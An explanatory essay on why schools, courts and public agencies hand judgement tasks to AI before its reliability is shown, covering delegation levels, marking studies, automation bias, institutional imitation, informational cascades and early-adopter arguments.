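# Why schools, courts and public agencies hand judgement tasks to AI before its reliability is shown

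## Judgement tasks, delegation and what counts as shown reliability

Schools, courts and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that used to depend on a person's judgement, such as marking essays, preparing rulings, flagging suspected fraud and assessing claims for support. Some of the software uses older statistical scoring methods. Much of the newer software consists of large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text and can read a document and write a response to it. Institutions often start using these systems before anyone has checked how well they do the job there. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the institution hands over and what it knew at the time.

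A teacher has thirty essays to mark, and her school's software displays a mark and a short comment for each. For one essay it displays 62. She skims the essay, sees nothing that clashes with that mark, and clicks to accept. The grade is formally hers, but the number came from the software, and she might have accepted a 58 or a 66 just as readily. This doesn't prove that anything went wrong, and the 62 may well be a better mark than she would have given at the end of a long evening.

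### Judgement tasks

A judgement task requires someone to weigh evidence or apply an open standard to a particular case. Marking an essay and assessing whether a witness is credible are both judgement tasks. Recording that the essay arrived on Tuesday is clerical work, and deducting five marks for each day of lateness applies a fixed rule. In the last two tasks, two careful people with the same facts will reach the same answer, and a third can check it.

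Most public administration mixes clerical tasks with judgement tasks. In a benefit claim, adding up the income on the payslips is clerical, but deciding whether the claimant concealed income takes judgement. The claimant may have left out a payment to deceive the agency, because they misread the form, or because it was a loan from a sister, and someone has to weigh these explanations. Software that adds up the income and then flags the claim for fraud has moved from clerical work to judgement, although the two outputs look much alike on the caseworker's screen.

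Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses the example of a dispute over which state's law governs a car accident. Under Wyoming's rule, the law of the state where the accident happened applies. Under South Dakota's standard, it is the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. A judge can apply the rule just by knowing where the accident happened, while the standard leaves room for argument.

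A single job can also include both routine tasks and tasks that need judgement. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried some families stayed in its system longer than necessary. Language tools could help staff see whether a case was progressing towards its stated goals, but they failed to detect the trajectories that take social-work training to recognise, which were the ones practitioners wanted help with.

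### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle, or largely settle, a judgement, whether or not a person formally signs it. An institution can hand over more or less of the work:

1. Summary: the system condenses the file, and a person decides with the condensed version in hand.
2. Recommendation: the system proposes an outcome, and a person adopts or rejects it.
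3. Default: the system's outcome stands unless a person changes it.
4. Final decision: the outcome takes effect with nobody in between.

Small design choices move a system along this scale. The teacher's 62 is nominally a recommendation, but it works as a default if the teacher can accept it with one click and has to justify any change in writing.

Even a summary that proposes nothing selects what the reader sees, and the reader cannot weigh what it leaves out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London, produced a second version of each with only the gender swapped, and had several models summarise both. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, showed no difference between men and women. Gemma, an open model from Google, downplayed women's needs more often than men's. Both models date from 2024, so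 the result is weak evidence about current ones, but any model that downplays needs could cause harm in the same way. Councils allocate care by need, and a social worker who reads only the summary will see less need. Police files carry a similar risk. *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, a 2026 paper on language models in policing, notes that omissions or additions could weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one.

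Readers may also fail to notice the influence. In a preregistered experiment with 278 participants, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) showed people product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries of those reviews. Whichever source came first anchored participants' opinions, and they often underestimated how far the summary had moved them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a larger experiment with 2,004 participants, found that summaries above search results shifted attitudes and policy support towards the summary's own stance. Caseworkers, unlike shoppers and web users, have training and a duty to read the file. But if the file's first page is an AI summary, they too will read the summary first, and the first source had the anchoring effect in the shopping experiment.

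A judgement is delegated, then, when the output effectively determines the decision, even if a person signs it. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this view of credit scores in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. The agency maintained that it only passed on information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice held that producing such a score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law, because the bank drew so strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would generally have been unable to.

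The ruling interprets one article of one regulation, but its test is useful in other settings. If a teacher changes only one in two hundred of the marks that software gives, the software is doing the grading by that test. She may change so few because the software's marks are right, so this alone is not a criticism.

### Accuracy, consistency and validity

"Right" can mean several things here. Accuracy is closeness to the correct answer. Consistency is getting the same answer when the same case comes round again. Validity concerns whether the output measures what it is supposed to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, whose organisation runs AI-assisted writing assessments, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will agree on the score, yet the score reveals little about how well a pupil writes. (Assessment specialists call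 consistency "reliability", which is a narrower use of the word than the one in "shown reliability" below.)

A system can be consistent without being as accurate or valid, so a school that tests only for consistency can miss serious problems. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models were very consistent, and their marks barely changed when the researchers ran 165 of the assignments five more times. Their accuracy was moderate. Where human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models put them about three points apart. On average, the models marked work that humans had put below 50 more than 11 points too high, and first-class work almost 12 points too low. On validity, the models' combined marks were associated with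 20 of 33 surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while human marks were associated with five.

Measuring accuracy also requires deciding what counts as an error, which is difficult for judgement tasks. In the car accident study, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, a case that earlier researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. The model chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. One state's law capped a badly injured woman's non-economic damages at $250,000, although a court had found she was owed $750,000, and the judges avoided the cap more often than the law allowed. They may have been exercising the discretion that a standard gives them, or doing what they thought was just. In a war crimes appeal, an older model, GPT-4o, also followed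 precedent more closely than federal judges had, and in this it resembled law students. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran ask whether that made it a better or worse judge, and they do not think progress in AI will settle the question.

### Three questions about a tool

An institution that has made that decision still has three separate things to find out: how accurate the tool is, how it compares with the people who do the job now, and how good the decisions are when people use the tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) sets out these three questions in a review of risk scores in criminal courts.

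Most published figures concern the tool alone. CoGrader, for example, advertises that its essay grader came within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses (EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, 2026). The significance of that figure depends on how long the scale is and how the scores are spread across it. A high accuracy figure can even be worthless when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending will be right more than 95% of the time.

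Comparing an AI system with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured error rate of the people or process the system would assist or replace. Institutions seldom have this figure, and it can be worse than expected. In university marking, an imperfect tool may still agree with a lecturer's marks about as closely as a second lecturer would. Earlier studies, which Corsi and colleagues use as their benchmark, found correlations between two human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). The best single model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, well inside the human range. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the best models reached 0.46 and 0.43, slightly below it.

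Knowing how accurate a tool is, and how accurate a person is without it, doesn't show how accurate the person will be when using it. In an invented example, a tool marks 90 of 100 essays correctly. A teacher working alone marks 85 correctly, including eight of the ten that the tool gets wrong. When she sees the tool's marks, she accepts most of its mistakes and overrules it on twelve essays it had marked correctly, so she gets fewer right than either she or the tool would alone.

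| | Essays the tool gets right (90) | Essays the tool gets wrong (10) | Correct marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Teacher alone | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| Teacher using the tool | 78 | 2 | 80 |

The tool is accurate and marks better than the teacher, but the pupils get less accurate marks than before the school bought it. If she had overruled it only on the eight essays where she would have known better, 98 marks would have been correct. The two versions differ only in when she trusts the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other available evidence, would explain the mistakes she let through, but not the twelve correct marks she changed to wrong ones.

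*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review of human-AI collaboration, cites a case in which people using AI were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. That review and *Confirmation bias* (2025) both draw on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, particularly in decision tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two years of that period showed no overall effect in either direction.

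Newer evidence is more favourable. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even with a weak model. But in a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, as it does when it suggests a grade, the human-AI teams gained nothing on the items the AI got wrong.

Part of the explanation may be what each party knows. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with the AI's. If the two overlap and she treats them as independent, she counts the shared evidence twice. Under some conditions, a more capable AI then makes the person and the AI together less accurate.

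The only randomised field trial of a risk score in courts so far found little change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time, and that their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the score.

### Shown reliability and premature delegation

Shown reliability is evidence that a system, used as it will be in practice, keeps errors below a stated level for the particular task and people involved. The best AI systems of late 2026 are very capable on a great many tests, including legal ones, and results from even a year ago tend to understate their abilities. But a benchmark result is not evidence about a particular court or school. GPT-5 earned its perfect score on a tidy file that included written findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every authority cited, whereas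 a working court has to deal with disputed facts and missing documents.

The marking study used the same models, prompt designs and subject at all three universities, yet average error was about three points higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Differences in the mix of grades explained only an eighth of that gap. Corsi and colleagues conclude that validation elsewhere "licenses nothing locally". The direction of the error also varies between studies. Their models marked lower than humans on average, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study that found the opposite. Newer models may mark better than those in either study, but a university that wants to rely on one still has to check whether it does so on its own students' work.

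Premature delegation is delegation before reliability has been shown to the standard that the stakes require. Whether a delegation is premature depends on how much a wrong output would harm the person concerned, how easily someone can notice and reverse it, and what evidence the institution had, or could reasonably have obtained, when it handed the task over. Suggesting a mark on a practice essay requires little evidence, since the pupil can query the mark the next day. Stopping a family's income on suspicion of fraud requires a great deal, because the rent falls due before any appeal. The standard cannot be perfection in either case, since waiting also leaves people with wrong decisions where human judgement is poor. An adoption gate, a decision point with evidence requirements fixed in advance, is one way to keep enthusiasm or a deadline from influencing the standard.

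Whether a delegation was premature depends on what had been shown when the decision was made, not on how it turned out. If an agency lets an untested system cut off benefits, the delegation is premature even if an audit two years later finds that the system made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. The agency risked other people's income without knowing whether the system was reliable, and the good result was luck. By contrast, a school might try a marking tool on its own pupils' essays, compare it with two teachers marking independently, check what happens when teachers use it, and restrict it to homework. If a supplier's update then shifts the marks, and some pupils get grades that are too low for a fortnight until a routine check catches the error, the school was unlucky, but its delegation was not premature because it had tested the tool first.

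## Status and imitation among institutions

Testing a tool locally takes time and staff, and the result may be unwelcome. Sociologists have an explanation for why organisations skip this step. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt practices their society regards as rational and modern, and that doing so improves their chances of survival "independent of the immediate efficacy of the acquired practices and procedures".

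### Adoption for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan give the example of a company that hires economists to analyse its plans. Even if nobody reads or believes the analyses, they reassure investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. Using an accepted technique, they write, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", which benefits whoever has to answer for the organisation. Similarly, a benefits agency with a fraud-detection system can point to it when a legislator asks what the agency is doing about fraud, while an agency still testing one has a weaker answer, even if it is right to be cautious.

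Public institutions are especially likely to copy one another because outsiders find their work hard to judge. A car manufacturer that adopts a bad technique will probably lose sales because buyers can inspect the car, but nobody can inspect a school leaver's education in the same way. People and governments keep funding and using schools almost automatically, and judge them partly by whether they have the right programmes and credentials. Judgement tasks are even harder to check. Two competent markers can disagree about an essay, so a school can use a poor marking tool for a long time before anyone can say with confidence that its marks are wrong.

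Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to keep such practices at some distance from their daily work and to avoid inspecting them closely. If a school announces a marking tool and the teachers ignore it, the school has wasted money but has not delegated any marking. A problem arises if teachers with too many essays begin to accept the tool's marks, which the school never checked. The article is a theoretical argument with illustrations and no measurements, so it does not show how often this happens.

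### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They called this tendency institutional isomorphism and traced it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from the bodies an organisation depends on and from public expectations. For example, an agency may get its budget from a government that wants every service to be digital by default. Canada and the UK both set up central digital departments with that aim, and *Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2024) counts these departments among the sources of coercive pressure on public bodies.

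Under mimetic pressure, organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others. Madan and Ashok cite research on South Korean local governments that imitated their peers' use of digital technology.

Normative pressure comes from professions and their networks, which spread ideas of good practice. The GovAI Coalition, a network of about 850 government agencies, was founded in 2023 to develop policies and buying practices for vetting AI tools. According to GovTech's *Report Offers Guidance for Government on AI Adoption*, San José, a founding member, rates each tool a city department wants to deploy as low, medium or high risk. Growing more alike is not bad in itself, since agencies that copy San José will also become more careful.

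Endacott and Leonardi's *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* adds a process that begins after adoption. AI tools learn from data pooled across many organisations and tend to suggest what suits the average user. The argument is mainly conceptual and uses scheduling software as its example. By the same reasoning, if many universities mark with the same model, their marks may drift towards the same pattern. A university that compares its marks with its neighbours' would then be reassured by the agreement, even though it is not evidence that the marks are right.

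### Two reasons to copy

A head teacher hears that two nearby schools have bought an AI marking tool. She may think that they probably tried it first and know something she doesn't, or she may worry that parents and inspectors will think her school old-fashioned. In the first case she wants to know whether the tool works, but in the second that question hardly affects her decision.

A school leader may copy other schools' purchase of an AI marking tool to learn from them or to keep up appearances. The purchase looks the same in both cases, but her conduct before and after it can reveal her motive. If she copied to learn, she should welcome a credible audit that finds the tool marks badly, and think again. A leader who copied for appearances has reason to ignore the audit until keeping the tool becomes embarrassing.

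A school leader's choice of which schools to copy is also evidence of her motive. If she wants to learn, she will probably look for schools with similar pupils and ask them about errors, whereas if she wants to look modern, she will probably copy famous schools and prefer a tool that parents can see to one that works unnoticed in the back office. This evidence is weaker, because a school may be famous partly for choosing well, in which case copying it is a sensible way to learn.

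The two motives also predict different effects as more schools adopt AI. The pressure to look modern should grow, but each further adoption can quickly stop adding any information.

### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes cascades in which each newcomer does best to follow those who went before and disregard its own evidence. A whole field can go wrong this way even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about status.

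Suppose schools decide one after another whether to adopt a marking tool. The tool is either good or bad, with equal odds. Each school runs a small private trial, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each school can also see what earlier schools decided, but not what their trials found. It adopts the tool if this evidence makes the tool more likely to be good than bad, and flips a coin if the odds are even.

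The first school has only its own trial to go on, so its decision reveals the result. If the first school adopts the tool, the second also adopts it when its own trial is favourable. When its trial is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it flips a coin. The chance that both schools adopt is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 for a good tool and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 for a bad one. The same reasoning gives the other outcomes.

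| First two schools | If the tool is good | If the tool is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| One adopts, one declines | 21% | 21% |
| Both decline | 19.5% | 59.5% |

Suppose both have adopted the tool and the third school's trial is unfavourable. If the tool is good, the chance of two adoptions followed by an unfavourable trial is 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.1785. If it is bad, the chance is 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.1365. The chance that the tool is good is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so the third school adopts it despite its own trial. It would also have adopted after a favourable trial, so other schools can't infer its trial result from its decision. The fourth school and every school after it face the same choice with the same information.

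If the first two schools disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third school decides as if it were the first. Each pair of schools starts a right cascade 59.5% of the time, starts a wrong one 19.5% of the time, and otherwise leaves the next pair to begin again. In the long run, about 25% of cascades are wrong (0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195)). Every later school adopts a bad tool in half of these wrong cascades and turns down a good one in the other half, so the model is no reason to expect too much adoption rather than too little.

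Copying is still more accurate than relying only on one's own trial, which would be wrong 30% of the time. But the schools do far worse than they could by pooling what they know. If 25 of them published their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. In a cascade, later trials never inform anyone else's decision, so the number of adopters is weak evidence that the tool is good. An outsider should put the chance that it is good at about 75% after two adoptions, and should not raise that estimate even after two hundred in a row.

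A slightly better-informed leader can make the whole group more likely to be wrong. Suppose everyone knows that the first school's trial is right 71% of the time and all the others 70%. The second school then follows the first whatever its own trial shows, and the rest do the same. Every school's decision now depends on one trial and is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% when all the trials are equally reliable.

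A cascade rests on so little information that a small amount of new evidence can break it. If someone publishes an unfavourable audit that is no more accurate than one school's trial, the chance that the tool is good falls from 75% to 57%. A school whose own trial is also unfavourable then estimates the chance at 36% and declines the tool, however many others have adopted it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private evidence is right 75% of the time, the cascade that reaches the thousandth decision-maker is correct 81% of the time with no public evidence and 98% of the time with an average of ten published results along the way.

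One possible real case comes from a village in New Mexico, where a new hybrid maize yielded three times as much as the old seed. Among 84 growers, the share using it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The villagers cared about taste as well as yield, and they had decided that the new maize tasted worse.

### Where the model departs from practice

The schools in the example have independent evidence, but real schools often don't. If they all attend the same supplier's demonstration, and it misleads people 30% of the time, they will be wrong together 30% of the time. A second school's decision to adopt then adds no evidence about the tool beyond the first's. Refusals are also harder to see than the model assumes. A school that tries a tool and turns it down has little reason to announce this, so anyone who counts only the adopters will overrate it.

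Corsi and colleagues' marking study showed that a tool does not work equally well everywhere. So a neighbour's good experience is a weaker guide than the model implies, even if the neighbour tested the tool carefully.

Imitation may do the most damage when earlier adopters had no evidence at all. If the first two schools bought an AI tool to look modern, or because an education ministry told them to, their decisions are not evidence of whether it works. A third school that is honestly trying to learn may still treat them as two favourable trials. Later adopters can then see an informed consensus in a trend that began with a few purchases made for status.

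Unlike the institutions in the model, real ones can also talk to one another, wait for results and reverse a decision that turns out badly, and each of these makes more evidence available.

The example also assumes that adopting a bad tool is as harmful as refusing a good one. Where a bad tool would do serious harm, 57% confidence is far too low to justify adoption. In the example, no number of adopters justifies more than 75% confidence, so an agency that needs more has to find better evidence, for instance by running its own test.

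### What officials report

The theory is easier to apply than to test. *Institutional Theory (IT) and Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)*, for instance, attributes AI adoption to regulation, industry benchmarks and competitive imitation, but it is a theoretical essay with no original data.

Between April and June 2022, Madan and Ashok surveyed people working on technology in Canada's federal, provincial and municipal governments, and analysed 272 responses. Respondents rated how strongly various pressures drove their organisation to adopt new technologies, and rated the benefits of AI, such as better decisions and fewer errors. The researchers estimated which pressures were associated with higher perceived benefits, and how each pressure was related to the influence of consultants. In the table, 0.208 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the pressure was associated with a rise of about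 a fifth of a standard deviation in perceived benefits.

| Pressure | Link with perceived benefits of AI | Link with consultants' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' demands for better service | 0.208* | 0.129* |
| Political mandates and oversight | 0.017 | 0.320* |
| Competition, economic and demographic change ("mimetic") | 0.066 | 0.323* |
| Professional and outside networks | 0.060 | 0.290* |

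\* Statistically significant.

Only citizens' demands were significantly linked to perceived benefits. Interviews with 38 people, some of whom had also answered the survey, were consistent with this. Interviewees described rivalry between chief information officers who wanted to show leadership, and one adviser said that senior decision-makers read about AI in Forbes and the newspapers and concluded that they had to have it too. But most thought such pressures were marginal, mainly because few comparable organisations had yet shown that AI was worth having. A director of internal audit said his organisation would wait to see how other departments got on, which would mean copying them in order to learn from their results and not just from their decisions to adopt AI.

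If officials had come to believe in AI because their peers were using it, the survey should have found a stronger link between mimetic pressure and perceived benefits. This partly counts against a simple status account, but Meyer and Rowan never claimed that organisations have to believe in what they adopt. An agency could buy a system to keep up appearances while its staff rated the benefits of AI as low, and the survey measured perceived benefits, not purchases. Its questions on mimetic pressure covered competition, economic change and demographic change, none of which is quite the same as copying peers. The result for citizens' demands is also ambiguous, because Madan and Ashok describe meeting those demands as a way for public bodies to stay relevant and legitimate. The full model explained about 19% of the variation in perceived benefits, leaving most of it unexplained.

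Consultants' influence was significantly linked to every kind of pressure, but its direct link to perceived benefits was not significant. Consultants may well carry the same ideas from one client to the next, and they have services to sell. However, the survey cannot show which came first, since an agency already under pressure may hire consultants to relieve it. It also measured their influence with a single question. If consultants do spread adoption, they also weaken the evidence that later adopters rely on, because five agencies following one firm's advice look like five separate judgements.

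*Artificial intelligence adoption in public organisations*, a 2026 case study of Italy's National Social Security Institute by Paglieri, Scalabrini and colleagues, found motives that have even less to do with status. The researchers interviewed ten senior executives and examined strategy documents, regulations and performance data. The main drivers were an ageing population, constitutional duties to provide social protection, and tight budgets. These pressures are real, though executives might prefer to explain their decisions by duty rather than fashion. A heavy workload explains why an agency wants help, but not, by itself, why it would skip a test. The Italian institute kept measuring its systems' performance under all of these pressures.

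Both studies mostly cover older kinds of AI. The Canadian survey predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Italian institute did not use large language models during the study period. Pressure from above to use AI may have grown since then. In the Canadian interviews, an assistant deputy minister said that no minister had ever told him to use machine learning. More recently, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote a National Academies report on AI in US state and local government, described "a lot of pressure, often coming from the top down", according to GovTech. This is one expert's impression of another country, so it is weaker evidence than a survey.

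International rankings of governments' readiness for AI could add to this pressure. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations whose output is hard to value rely on outside signs of worth, such as prizes and endorsements, and a high place in a ranking would be another. To find out whether rankings lead agencies to buy tools they haven't tested, researchers would need records of what agencies bought after a ranking came out and what they had tested beforehand.

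## Early-adopter stories and the argument for adopting early

An early-adopter narrative is a public story that presents adopting first as leadership and waiting as falling behind. Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent of schools in Los Angeles, told such a story in March 2024 when he launched a chatbot called Ed. "No other technology can deliver real time on this promise," he told parents and students, adding, "We know it will succeed." The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* also reports that educators in the state feared that if they missed the "AI revolution", their students would fall behind.

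Politicians can also present waiting as leadership. In September 2026 New York City announced a pause on generative AI in its schools. In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office called it the broadest in the nation. Announcing a pause, like announcing early adoption, is not evidence about whether a tool works.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The term "early adopter" comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers studied how new ideas and techniques spread, and sorted people by when they adopted them. The first 2.5% are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters. An early majority and a late majority follow, with 34% each, and the last 16% are laggards. The cut-offs come from a bell curve of adoption dates, so the categories are based only on timing. But the names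 also suggest merit, because "laggard" is pejorative and Rogers described early adopters as respected people whose neighbours ask them for advice.

In later editions Rogers warned of a pro-innovation bias in his own field. Researchers tended to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation, the sooner the better, and that nobody should alter or reject it. He thought this was partly because organisations promoting the innovations often paid for the research, and partly because successful innovations leave much more evidence to study than failed ones.

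In Rogers's own doctoral research in Iowa in the 1950s, for example, one farmer refused the chemicals that agricultural experts recommended because he believed they killed earthworms and songbirds. He got the worst score on Rogers's scale of innovativeness, which put him among the laggards. Rogers later recognised that the man had been farming organically.

Calling an institution an "early" adopter assumes that the technology will later become established. A school that buys a product which disappears within the year was not ahead of anyone, but it can't know this on launch day.

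### The argument

A careful official could make a good case for adopting early without any appeal to status:

1. People now make these decisions badly, slowly or both.
2. AI already makes some judgements better than people do.
3. Institutions learn to use AI well only by using it.
4. Models improve so fast that an evaluation is out of date when it ends.
5. Waiting therefore does more harm than the errors of early use.

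Supporters of early adoption take account of easily overlooked people whom the present system fails. A claimant who waits an extra eight months because an agency is still testing its software will probably never appear in a news story about AI.

### Slow and mistaken human decisions

Human judgement is often poor. Some pairs of university markers agree only loosely about the same work, and many institutions don't have enough skilled people. Dominic King, a vice-president for health at Microsoft AI, calls the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in care (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). King has a product to promote, but few hospital managers would disagree. Teachers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Jen Roberts, a San Diego high school teacher, told reporters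 that a tool that suggests grades saved her time and reduced burnout, although it sometimes gave a student the wrong grade.

The best objection is that a shortage of people is a reason to want help, but doesn't show that a particular tool provides it. An agency with a backlog could also hire staff or simplify its forms. Tired markers make different mistakes from one another, and some of these cancel out across a pupil's subjects. But if every school uses one model that marks strong essays too low, the same pupils lose marks every time.

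So this premise holds in many places, but an institution needs its own human baseline to know how bad its decisions are.

### Where AI already does better

Some of the best evidence that AI can outperform people at a judgement task comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented a system called MAI-DxO, and a paper in *Science* reported the study behind it.

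Microsoft's test gave the AI limited information at the start, as in a consultation, whereas many tests of medical AI provide all the symptoms and results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, revises its hypotheses as the results come in, and orders more tests if needed. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge one another.

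On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, so the advantage is not limited to rare diseases.

The size of the gap depends on whether the doctors could use references. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians without textbooks or web searches were right on 22% of the 304 journal cases. Microsoft's claim that its system was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors rests on that comparison. Compared with doctors who had references, which is closer to how doctors normally work, the system was 2.3 times as accurate.

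Even the 36% is not a hospital's error rate. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were not specialists working together, and that hospitals usually send such puzzling cases to specialists or teams. The simulation measured whether the system named the right disease and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, did not establish what would happen to patients. The figures also do not show how well a doctor diagnoses when using the system, which a hospital that keeps its doctors needs to know. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

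Even so, a system that is right more than twice as often as a general physician could help many people who can't see a specialist, which is a strong reason to run the hospital study soon. The result is much weaker evidence of how well AI would perform in schools and benefits agencies. Researchers can score every answer on a published medical case because the diagnosis is known, but nobody has a comparable answer key for whether a claimant meant to hide income.

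### Learning by using

Some facts about a tool can be learned only by using it. A school can test a marking tool's accuracy on old essays, but that test won't show whether teachers will overrule the tool when they should. Staff also need practice to learn where a tool is weak. An institution that never uses AI will have no employees who can judge a supplier's claims.

However, an institution that uses AI learns about its errors only if it hears of them. Suppose an agency's software wrongly rejects a claim and the claimant gives up. The agency records a closed case, which looks the same as a correct rejection. If the software clears a fraudulent claim, nobody investigates, and the agency records another success. After a year of this, the staff may feel experienced and confident without knowing the software's error rate.

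An institution can also learn most of this from a small number of cases. In a silent trial, the people making the decisions don't see the tool's output, so its mistakes affect nobody. Wide use is also hard to undo. Bhardwaj argues in *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice* that AI companies become more indispensable and harder to challenge as governments build their products into public services. By the time an agency learns that a tool is bad, it may have lost the staff who could do the work without it.

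### Evaluations that go out of date

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated that work in November and found that models' abilities are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure. If a university spends a year evaluating a marking tool, the model it tested may be out of date by the time it reports.

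Experts have also guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, the best model's was about five hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a newer model had reached about 12 hours by early March, and she already thought her forecast much too cautious. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

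The pace of growth is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

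Most of these tasks are in software and have answers that a computer can check. That is a problem for a school or court, because progress on judgement is harder to measure and seems less advanced. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments, a task much like marking an essay. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. But models are getting better at judgement too. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

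A 50% success rate is also far too low for most public decisions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar, since the trends at 50% and 80% are alike. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of improvement, but an agency needs to know how reliable its own tool is now.

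AI can perform much worse on an organisation's own work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator who argues against forecasts of very fast progress, and extrapolations are easier to fault than measurements. Still, if AI companies see such a gap in their own work, a county benefits office should expect one too.

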